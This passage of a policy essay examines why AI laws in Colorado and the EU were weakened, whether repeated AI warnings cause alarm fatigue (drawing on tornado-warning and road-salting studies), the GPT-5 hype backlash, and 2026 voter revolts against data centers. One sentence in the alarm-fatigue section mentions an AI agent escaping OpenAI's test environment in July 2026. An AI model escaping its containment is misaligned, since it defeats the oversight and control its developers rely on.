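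On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law removes the duty of care, the risk programmes, the assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people when automated technology has materially influenced an important decision about them. Anyone the decision goes against can correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider the decision. EPIC, a privacy group that supports strong state laws, complains that many of the industries likely to make such decisions are exempt.

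Under Colorado's 2024 law, a landlord who used a program to screen tenants would have had to look for discrimination before the program turned anyone away. Under the new law, he has to tell an applicant about the program after she is rejected, and she has to notice the problem and complain. Discrimination remains illegal, since the new law states that the state's existing anti-discrimination laws apply.

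### Why did they retreat?

There are at least four possible explanations: the rules were mistaken, companies lobbied against them, governments feared falling behind economically, or the rules were being revised as most big laws are. Each would leave somewhat different evidence.

Colorado's new law mainly changed what companies must do about "consequential decisions." It defines those decisions in largely the same way as the old law, according to DLA Piper (2026), although it regulates a narrower range of technology. If the old rules had misunderstood their target, we would expect legislators to have changed the definition more. Legislators seem to have disagreed about the cost of the duties, and they were already doing so in 2024, before anyone could have learned from using the law.

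Some independent evidence suggests that state officials understood AI's risks poorly. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports by AI committees in 18 states and found that they discussed benefits more than risks, which they covered briefly and vaguely. But officials who underestimate risks would be more likely to write weak rules than excessive ones. The study also examined committee reports rather than laws.

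Lobbying would explain why Colorado removed the most expensive duties and kept the cheaper ones. *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, describes several years of negotiation during which many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state. But the outcome would also make sense if the companies were right about the costs, which nobody can check because the law never took effect.

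The lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation. Legislators had been trying to revise the law since Polis signed it, as CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, long before xAI sued or Trump issued his order. The suits probably affected how much the legislature gave up and how quickly it agreed.

Fear of falling behind played a part in both places, and officials said so openly. Polis's office said the new law would "keep Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's announcement of the AI Act's amendment, a Cypriot minister called the change a step towards a more competitive Europe.

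The EU was loosening many other laws at the same time. Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten packages to simplify EU rules, on subjects including farming, chemicals, defence and cars. Premature regulation does not explain the changes to farming rules. Much of the pressure on the AI Act therefore came from a general campaign to cut regulation, and a well-timed AI law would probably have faced it too.

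The late standards are still a real problem, which the competitiveness campaign did not invent. The amendment also contains changes that look like ordinary revision and that neither lobbying nor economic fear would predict. It bans a new category of AI systems in response to "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people and had spread since the EU passed the law. It also lets the EU's AI Office enter companies' premises when it investigates certain AI systems built on general-purpose models.

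The EU probably misjudged the timing of its rules, and a campaign for competitiveness then made the delay longer. In Colorado, pressure from companies and fear of losing business explain what happened better than any discovery about AI. Enforcement would provide better evidence. If the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027 and companies can comply at a reasonable cost, the original rules were sound but badly scheduled. If the EU delays the duties again after the standards are finished, lobbying or economic fear will look like the better explanation.

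### Can legislators build rules to be revised?

Supporters of early regulation reply that a first attempt does not have to be right if it is easy to correct. A law can include reporting duties like those California's experts recommended, set a review date, and let a regulator change technical details without a new legislative vote. This is close to what Collingridge recommended.

Some reporting duties have lasted. In December 2020 the federal government told its agencies to list the ways they used AI. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2024 memorandum added further protections, including a right to notice and a right to opt out, and how the Trump administration removed those two in April 2025 but kept the lists. Colorado instead dropped the reports to the attorney general and kept the notices to the public. Disclosure duties seem to survive more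 easily than others, but a government may keep the ones that give it the least information.

A power to revise a rule also helps only if someone uses it. The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold by itself unless the parliament or the member states' governments object. Experts, including Yoshua Bengio, supported revising the threshold in 2025, and France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, and in September the threshold was still 10^25. The full legislative process is supposed to be slower, but it took only about eight months to delay the high-risk rules.

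The law does not specify a formula or schedule for updating the threshold, so the Commission can put off the decision indefinitely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation for regular reviews. Officials would have to justify the threshold at each review, but lobbyists would also know when to press for changes.

American copyright law shows that a bad early rule can also last for decades. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, with strong support from both parties, when the internet was still new to most people. The law made it illegal to bypass the digital locks that protect films, music and software, even to make a copy that copyright law allowed. Critics argue that it made computer systems less secure by scaring researchers away from studying encryption, and that it did little to reduce piracy.

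Congress had included a review that lets the Librarian of Congress exempt certain uses from the ban every three years, and security researchers have benefited from this. But the exemptions are temporary, and the Librarian cannot legalise the sale of tools for breaking the locks or repeal the ban, which is still in place 28 years later.

This law probably differs from Colorado's in who wanted to keep it. Film studios and record companies benefit from the ban on breaking digital locks and have defended it. The people Colorado's law would have protected, such as rejected tenants, are scattered and mostly don't know that a program was used to judge them, while the companies it would have burdened were organised from the start. A premature AI rule is therefore more likely to be weakened than to become permanent, unless powerful companies come to depend on it, as large developers might with a licence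 that their smaller rivals can't afford.

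## Do early warnings and hype wear out the public and its leaders?

Winning back people who heard a warning, waited, and decided that nothing was going to happen may be harder than amending a premature rule. American polls show little sign that the public has dismissed warnings about AI in this way. Some officials in Washington dismissed them for a time, most openly in August 2025, after OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 disappointed many people, but it is hard to find a policy that changed as a result.

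### "Too successful too soon"

In 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on the risks of advanced AI, worried that early warnings could wear out the public and its leaders. Famous scientists and company heads were signing warnings about extinction, and political leaders had begun to take them seriously. Ó hÉigeartaigh shared the concern and thought that so much support might prove necessary even then, but he feared that the campaign had been "too successful too soon".

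His argument depended on when dangerous AI would arrive. He thought AI capable of threatening human existence was probably more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty or thirty, while people who followed the news had the impression that it was close. If he was right, the next few years would bring useful products and some of the harms that critics of existing AI already described, but nothing near extinction. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would start to look silly. He compared it with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the world's finite resources that many people remember as a failed prophecy. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would be embarrassed and harder to persuade again, just as the period of greatest danger began.

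Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and that the work has to start now because it will take a long time and the AI could come early. He also advised them not to antagonise researchers who study present harms, since in five years those researchers might appear to have been right.

Several people who replied expected the technology to keep the warnings credible. One argued that even if transformative AI were still decades away, AI in 2033 would be doing impressive things and people would sense that more was coming, so few would say that the advocates of 2023 had raised a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument and rated it plausible to likely. Another reader thought that even if research stalled, assistants, companions and automated work would affect so many people that nobody would dismiss AI as they had dismissed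 nanotechnology.

But impressive products could also make AI seem harmless. One critic of the optimistic view expected people to enjoy the benefits, see no large disaster, and accuse the "doomers" of slowing down something wonderful. The critic also expected developers to train chatbots to behave well, so that AI would seem fine to anyone who didn't think hard about it. Someone replied that as more people used AI, it would contribute to more terrible events, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide.

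Three years later, the optimists' predictions about public opinion have proved more accurate. Most American adults under 30 use chatbots, and they have become much more worried about AI since 2022. The critic was more accurate about some politicians. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own scenario could still come true by 2028, but it assumed a long lull in which AI did nothing very alarming, and that assumption did not hold in 2026.

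### Attention can fade when nobody was wrong

People can also lose interest in a danger they still believe in. The economist Anthony Downs described how this happens in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay. He thought that attention to many domestic problems in the United States passes through five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may already be bad, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
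2. Dramatic events make the public notice, and people are confident that society can solve the problem if it tries.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, including sacrifices by groups that benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest declines, as some people get discouraged, others find the subject too threatening to think about, and others are bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
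5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created during the second stage often keep working.

Downs's account is less gloomy than it sounds, because in its last stage the institutions created while attention was high can outlast that attention. Later research on American government found that organisational activity in a policy area usually peaked with public concern or just after it. If attention is going to fade anyway, what officials set up first matters a good deal. The British and American AI institutes, which outlasted the enthusiasm of 2023, are institutions of this kind.

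AI fits the rest of the cycle less well. The second stage resembles 2023, but most voters have not had to make sacrifices for AI safety, so they have had little reason to be put off by them. AI also keeps producing new events, since companies release more powerful models every few months, while polluted rivers look much the same from year to year.

Critics of Downs have argued that his model has too many stages and neglects the ways attention can be sustained. People with an interest in the outcome also try to influence how much attention an issue gets. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, treat this influence as a source of political power, along with the ability to frame the issue favourably. A year of low public attention to AI might therefore be due to the companies' good public relations, so it would be weak evidence that people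 had tired of the subject.

### What false alarms do to people

Alarm fatigue is the claim that people lose interest because earlier alarms proved false, which is narrower than Downs's claim. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from laboratory studies and research on severe weather warnings.

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes a long series of early experiments in which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock. He varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and the chance to take protective action, and tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restored credibility. In one set-up, three warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any time before it. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz found the false alarm effect to be fairly strong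 and reliable. He also looked for conditions in which false alarms would weaken people's fear without weakening their protective behaviour, or the reverse. This distinction matters for AI because most polls measure fear.

Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used those differences to study casualties from 1986 to 2004. It found that, among otherwise similar tornadoes, more people died where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%.

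Those are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did when the siren sounded. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a storm whether they had taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted, even though they did not think false alarms were more common where they lived. Residents may pick up local habits without forming a view about the forecasts, or something else about those counties may explain the difference.

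*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) later found no such effect in four online surveys with about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States. Actual false alarm ratios did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. Perhaps cautious people notice more warnings and so remember more of the false ones. The surveys had limited power to find an effect of the actual ratio because nearly all participants lived in areas where it was high. About 30% were in counties where none of the recent warnings had been followed by a tornado.

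Research on hurricanes is more reassuring. In surveys, most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would evacuate again. Trainor and colleagues note that much of the older work on hurricanes and floods also found no cry-wolf effect.

### Salting the roads

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*) had psychology students play the manager of a road maintenance company. For each of 60 winter nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, while not salting led to a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing.

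The best strategy follows from the expected cost. If p is the probability of freezing, not salting costs $5,000 × p on average, so salting is worthwhile when

$5,000 × p > $1,000, or p > 20%.

On a night with a 25% chance of ice, salting saves $250 on average, even though the salt is wasted three times out of four. A good adviser in this game will therefore give many false alarms, and every warning can be the right advice even if most turn out to be false.

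Most of the students also got advice from a computer. It recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the student. Students rated their trust from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely). A compliance score of 1.00 meant the advice had no effect on decisions.

| Chance of freezing that triggered a warning | Share of warnings that were false | Trust | Compliance |
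|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% (the best advice) | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the most alarmist adviser least and made worse decisions with it, so there was a cry-wolf effect, but a moderate one. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), which announced the paper, described it the same way. Results did not differ significantly between the 20% and 30% triggers. Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of no false alarm effect, which is fair for that comparison but not for the adviser that warned almost every night.

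Keeping quiet to protect one's credibility can leave people worse off, as the bottom row of the table shows. The adviser in that row missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students rated it as trustworthy as any of the others, but a student who followed it exactly would have finished with nothing, compared with $15,000 for following the best advice. Simmons and Sutter likewise concluded that, for real tornadoes, the weather service could not save lives by accepting more missed storms in exchange for fewer false alarms. Lim and colleagues describe other research showing that missed tornadoes also lower trust in forecasters.

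Stating the odds worked better than warning less often. When the 20% adviser also gave the probability of freezing, students followed its advice more, made better decisions, and seemed to trust it a little more. In related laboratory studies of alarms, most people ignored many alarms if at least half were false, but far fewer did so once they knew how reliable the alarms were. An instruction to act that doesn't include the odds implies false certainty, so people feel misled when nothing happens.

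Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to be open about uncertainty therefore has some experimental support, but a probability alone can lead people to act too rarely. In an earlier version of the game, students who saw only a probability salted less often than others on nights when the chance of ice was just high enough to justify it, apparently because around 20% didn't feel like enough. Adding a recommendation to the probability mostly solved this. Explaining the advice, either by showing how to calculate the break-even point or by saying that following it would leave students better off in the long run, did not make them trust it more or decide better.

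### Is a warning about AI like a tornado warning?

The experiments suggest that a few failed warnings needn't ruin an expert's credibility, but that constant, overconfident ones will do it some damage. How far this applies to AI is uncertain, partly because it is hard to tell when a warning about AI has failed.

Warnings about technology can stay unsettled for decades, unlike a tornado warning, which covers a particular area for a particular time. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971. He chose cases a generation old because judging such warnings takes time and better knowledge. An opponent of AI regulation could sincerely declare after two quiet years that a prediction has failed, while the person who made it could sincerely reply after twenty that the danger is still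 coming.

Learning from experience is even harder when the warnings are about extinction. People who survive a tornado they were warned about can take the next siren more seriously, but nobody would survive to learn from a correct warning about extinction. Everyone who looks back on such warnings will therefore find that none has come true. If even a small chance of extinction justifies strong precautions, most justified warnings will also look like false alarms, just as most of the salt in the game was wasted. Smaller events of the same kind, such as the agent's escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, can make the warnings more credible.

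AI warnings also differ from weather warnings in who loses something by responding to a false alarm. A family that shelters from a tornado that never comes loses an hour's sleep, and a student who salts a dry road loses $1,000. Most voters do nothing when they hear a warning about AI, so they waste no effort if it proves false. But a minister may use up political capital on a bill, and a developer may delay a product. If people stop listening because their effort was wasted, officials and executives should tire of warnings sooner than the public does.

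Finally, distant dangers move people less, even before they tire of warnings. In a field experiment with real weather warnings, *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* found that people took more action when the forecast event was closer in time. Describing its likely impact as well as the weather did not lead them to do more. In *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age*, Breznitz (1986) puzzled over why the public was so little involved with the threat of nuclear war, although its consequences were terrible and well known. People who ignore AI may similarly be hopeful or in denial, and may never have tired of warnings about it.

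### Has the public stopped listening?

Americans' concern about AI has not collapsed since 2023. It stayed level in Pew's polls, and several surveys in the autumn of 2026 found majorities worried about where AI was heading. Concern would probably have fallen if people had tired of warnings, but these results don't rule out fatigue, which would first appear as a weaker reaction to new warnings.

Comparing the two main waves of warnings would be a better test of fatigue. Concern rose by 14 points in 2023, when people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time. Pew's 2026 poll was in June, before the September alarm, so it can't provide a comparable figure for the second wave. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good hardly changed between March and September, which might indicate fatigue, but YouGov reported that concern was rising quickly. This is too little evidence to tell whether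 the public is tiring of warnings.

Concern fell among Americans aged 50 to 64, which is the best hint of fatigue. But adults under 30 lived through the same warnings and became more worried, so the warnings alone can't explain the drop.

No published panel study or experiment seems to have followed the same people as they heard repeated warnings about AI and nothing terrible happened, then measured how they reacted to the next warning. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so it may be able to check whether the people most alarmed in 2023 were the ones who later calmed down. An experiment could also compare a warning that gives a date with one that gives a probability, and question participants again after the date had passed. For now, the case for public alarm fatigue about AI depends on an analogy with tornado warnings, and the evidence on those is mixed.

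### GPT-5 and the hype backlash

A hype backlash can happen even if no one has given a false alarm. People stop fearing AI because a product disappointed them, and safety advocates may then lose credibility over marketing claims they didn't make.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, and many people expected a leap of similar size. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the industry's claims, soon wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that they had not got one. He granted that there was good progress on many fronts, but considered GPT-5 "still part of the pack" and pointed out that a rival model, Grok 4, did better on a test called ARC-AGI-2.

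Many users had a different complaint, that the new model was colder than the old one. OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for them, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. He also predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, so he did not expect progress to stop. A chatbot's manner has very little to do with how dangerous AI might become, but this complaint became mixed with the others about the launch.

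Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted part of his post. He said the pessimists had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He did not deny that AI was improving, but he called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*.

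Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks", with five American companies competing vigorously, but said this could change (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). Fortune (2025) placed him between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who were then arguing publicly about AI's future.

He had a point about rapid take-off. If one company's model had begun improving itself very quickly, its rivals should have found it hard to catch up, but in August 2025 they were still managing to. This is evidence against only one route to disaster, though. Five companies with similar models can all make systems that help people build biological weapons, and competition gives each of them a reason to rush its safety tests. The similarity between the companies' models was also little evidence of how fast the whole group was advancing.

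Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, argued at the time that progress was still rapid and that OpenAI had made a mistake in using the name GPT-5 before it had a model from its giant new data centres. It predicted that policymakers would hear that AI was slowing down and would see preparing for transformative AI as less urgent. Within days, some people who followed Washington thought this was already happening, and they suspected that the slowdown story suited those who wanted American companies to win markets and face few rules. On this account, fewer people would have drawn conclusions about the future of AI from the same model if OpenAI had called it GPT-4.6.

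### Did the disappointment change policy?

Most of the Trump administration's turn away from AI safety came before GPT-5. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI more than six months before the launch, and the AI Action Plan came out two weeks before it. Sacks was using the new model to defend an existing policy.

Later events don't show much effect either. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September, less than two months after the launch, and Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December. Trump signed his order against state AI laws that month too, and disappointment with GPT-5 may have made the order easier to defend. But the attempt to block those laws had begun before the launch, so the order is weak evidence that GPT-5 changed anyone's mind. The backlash might have slowed work that never became public, such as a bill that a congressional office decided not to draft, but nobody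 has documented such a case.

Public concern about AI hardly changed after the episode. It was 50% in Pew's polls two months before GPT-5's release and 52% ten months after, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Advances in 2026 then made it hard to argue that AI was stalling. By June a new model's hacking skills had persuaded a House Democrat to support a federal bill, and by the autumn AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Sacks was still right that several companies were competing near the frontier, but anyone who had treated GPT-5 as evidence that powerful AI was far away now had to explain a year of very rapid progress. By September Sacks was making a different argument, that worried companies could simply slow down, which works just as well if AI is extremely powerful.

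Hype backlash may therefore be short-lived while AI keeps improving. People believe that a technology has stalled only until a new product contradicts them, and such a product has usually come within months. A real plateau of several years would be a much harder test of public attention. Most of the optimistic replies to Ó hÉigeartaigh assumed that AI would keep impressing people, though one reader thought the public would take AI seriously even if research stalled. Some earlier warnings about technology, such as those about the Y2K computer bug, lost credibility even though they had prompted useful work.

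### Tired voters or dismissive officials?

Officials' dismissal of AI warnings is much better documented than public fatigue. Sacks and Vance openly dismissed the warnings, and Trump called fears of extinction a hoax in September 2026. But no poll shows large numbers of people who once feared AI and now feel misled.

It is less clear that these officials had lost faith in warnings they once believed. Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that leaders who had spoken up would look foolish. The three men dismissing the danger had not been the ones warning of it in 2023, and they had political and economic reasons to oppose regulation whatever GPT-5 could do. A senator who called for licences in 2023 and was too embarrassed to mention them in 2026 would be more like the case he feared. Hawley and Blumenthal were instead pressing for a vote on an AI bill three years after they published their licensing outline.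 Altman, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, endorsed slower development in 2026. Rishi Sunak lost office in 2024, but AI had very little to do with it.

Officials' dismissal was also easy to reverse. Trump hosted the signing of a safety accord and announced a task force within about three weeks of calling extinction fears a hoax. Someone who had learned to ignore warnings would probably have taken longer to respond, though Trump may have been responding to the politics more than to the danger.

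In September 2026, Jacob Coxon said that company leaders feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, opponents of regulation will be able to quote that date, even though he said only that it could happen. Evan Hubinger's estimate from the same month, a more than 10% chance of human extinction within ten years, will be harder to refute, because someone who gives that figure may well expect humanity to survive. The road-salting experiments suggest that people trust a warning more when it includes a probability, but that many will not act on a 10% chance.

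## Does public attention land on the dangers that matter most?

People who keep taking AI seriously may still not worry most about the dangers experts fear most. In November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot contests related to AI, all of them about data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. The most common objection to data centers is that they use too much water, electricity and other resources. But a data center's effects on the town around it, such as higher electricity bills, don't show whether it runs a dangerous model.

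The main AI proposals in Congress in late 2026 are about frontier models. So far, voters have mostly acted on harms that affect them directly, while specialists have kept federal bills focused on frontier models. This division might not last if AI became a leading election issue.

### Why a popular cause may produce worse laws

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht says he thinks that as AI becomes more important to voters, politicians will pay attention, but what they do will have little to do with AI. He is arguing against a common belief among people who work on AI policy, who expect politicians to do roughly what the public wants done about AI.

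He starts from the premise that voters can see little of AI's effects. He expects most people to know within a few years that AI is a big deal, because data centers will be going up everywhere and the stock market will move with AI companies. But the benefits will mostly be slightly higher growth or faster drug discovery, which few people will credit to AI. Layoffs are much easier to notice. The dangers he takes most seriously, such as AI helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, may stay invisible until something goes badly wrong. Many of AI's critics also think it is a scam, so they struggle to imagine that it could be too powerful.

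When an issue becomes prominent, politicians connect it to the causes they already campaign on. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent decades attacking large corporations, came to support a pause in AI development. Senator Josh Hawley, a longtime critic of big technology companies, began criticizing AI laboratories. Leicht thinks it is usually too politically risky for politicians to take up an unfamiliar danger or work with new allies.

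Support for action on AI will depend on how well people can link AI to an older grievance and how angry they are about it at the time. If unemployment rises for unrelated reasons, voters will blame AI anyway. If the economy then improves, the pressure on politicians may disappear even though the models have become more dangerous. Such pressure makes politicians more willing to act but worse at choosing what to do. Leicht compares drawing more attention to AI to a gamble, because it makes the outcome less predictable without making it better on average.

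His advice depends on how exact a policy needs to be. He would keep quiet about subjects where a slightly wrong law could do more harm than good, including frontier safety rules and international treaties. He fears, for example, that heavy-handed rules would lead companies to use their best models only internally, where the public would have less influence over them. Companies and safety advocates both spend money on politics, and he suggests they use it to persuade politicians to talk about other things while negotiators work out a compromise.

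Other subjects will become prominent whatever anyone does, or need public pressure before policy can change. Job losses fit both descriptions, since Congress is unlikely to pass large-scale redistribution without that pressure. For these subjects, Leicht recommends preparing policies that politicians will want to adopt later. An advocate for workers might explain to populist politicians now why raising the corporate income tax would be better than taxing the tokens a model processes, and just as popular. Companies might prepare to support generous but temporary welfare payments.

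Leicht admits that his plan delays the public's say and that this worries him too. But he argues that voters elect representatives partly to work out solutions, and can judge the results afterwards. He would give officials until at least the next presidential election.

This answer is not very convincing. Voters can judge a record only if they hear about it, and Leicht wants people with money to help keep the subject out of political debate. Companies also have less reason to compromise when the public isn't paying attention. Leicht partly accepts this second point and warns companies that if they refuse every compromise, safety advocates will have good reason to appeal to the public.

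The history of American AI laws supports him only in part. California's SB 53, a fairly careful law, came from a panel of experts and a persistent state senator at a time when few voters ranked AI among their top concerns. But Congress has also worked with little voter attention to AI since 2023, and it has passed no safety rules for frontier developers.

### Seven in ten against a data center nearby

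Data centers are the best available test of Leicht's argument, because they are the part of AI that voters have fought over most. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May 2026, reported that 71% of Americans surveyed in March opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% strongly. Only 7% were strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

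Gallup then asked opponents for their reasons in an April web survey. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including water (18%) and energy (18%). About one in five mentioned traffic, lost land or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself.

Opposition to local data centers has also risen without a matching change in opinions about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), opposition rose from 49% in a February and March survey to 61% in one from 16 June to 19 July. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, a difference too small to be meaningful.

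Much of the gap between Annenberg's 49% and Gallup's 71%, from about the same time, probably arises because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter of them chose that answer in the summer.

Heavy users of AI are less worried about it than non-users, but they oppose local data centers almost as often. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of the heaviest users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet 60% of the heaviest users opposed a local data center, as did 64% of non-users. If fear of AI were the main reason for the opposition, the two groups should have differed much more on data centers.

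### Forty contests out of forty-one

On 3 November, voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a count by Bonatesta (2026) for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

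The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 wins came in non-binding votes, which only record residents' opinions. Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Piqua, for instance, approved a complete ban, while Defiance banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts.

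These places are not a fair sample of the country, since a town is more likely to hold such a vote if its residents are already fighting a project. But opposition to new data centers extends beyond a few towns. An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on them.

The results seem to conflict with national polls on how much AI matters to voters. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported that only 1% of voters in a post-election survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal said AI had driven their vote. Both findings can be true, because a voter choosing a senator has to weigh AI against prices and the war, while a ballot measure on a data center is about that issue alone.

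Candidates used the subject despite its low salience. According to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and candidates who supported bans or moratoriums won 12 of the 34 governor's races that had been called. Many candidates linked data centers to the cost of living. In Texas, where ranchers worried about their water, the new agriculture commissioner said his promise to fight data centers had been critical to his victory.

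A Newsweek analysis found that the lawmakers who had most strongly backed faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). This may be due more to the Republicans' bad year than to data centers.

Leicht's argument predicts most of this. Politicians tied AI to prices and water, which voters already cared about, and the resulting measures regulate land. None of the 41 contests was about testing a model or reporting an accident.

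Still, some of the opposition may come from a deeper unease about AI. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in a Newsweek webinar that objections about water and bills were not irrational, but that wider worries about AI influenced how people saw data centers. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, described focus groups in which people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was moving too fast and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done.

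Some people who fear AI may oppose data centers because they have had no other chance to vote on AI. Their town council can refuse a building permit, even though it has little influence over the speed of AI research. Judging by Gallup's figures, such people seem to be a minority of data center opponents, though some respondents may mention practical objections before their fear of AI.

### A moratorium with a long list of conditions

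On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took this fight to the national level by announcing a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers. Sanders' office described it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report PBS carried as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

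The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, though existing ones could keep running. The halt would end only when Congress had passed laws that:

- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before companies release them;
- prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it creates with the American people;
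- make sure that new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- let affected communities accept or reject each project, and guarantee union jobs on it.

Congress would also have to vote expressly to end the moratorium.

The first condition is a serious frontier safety proposal. It resembles the licensing system in Senator Schiff's later MONITOR Act, and the approval process would have to consider "the future of humanity" as well as privacy and civil rights. The bill's findings include a quote from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, about a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out.

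The other conditions make the bill hard to defend as a safety measure. If Congress created an excellent system for testing models but did not guarantee union jobs at data centers, construction would still have to stop. No law is likely to "prevent" AI from displacing workers, either, so the conditions for ending the moratorium might never be met.

The definition of a data center is also loose. It covers sites where companies develop or run AI at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling, whatever its computers are used for. A large supercomputer used only for weather forecasting could therefore count.

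Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) summarizes the bill as requiring that AI products not threaten "long-term economic and social stability", whereas the Senate bill refers to the future of humanity. She mentioned "existential harm" in her own statement, but her examples were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

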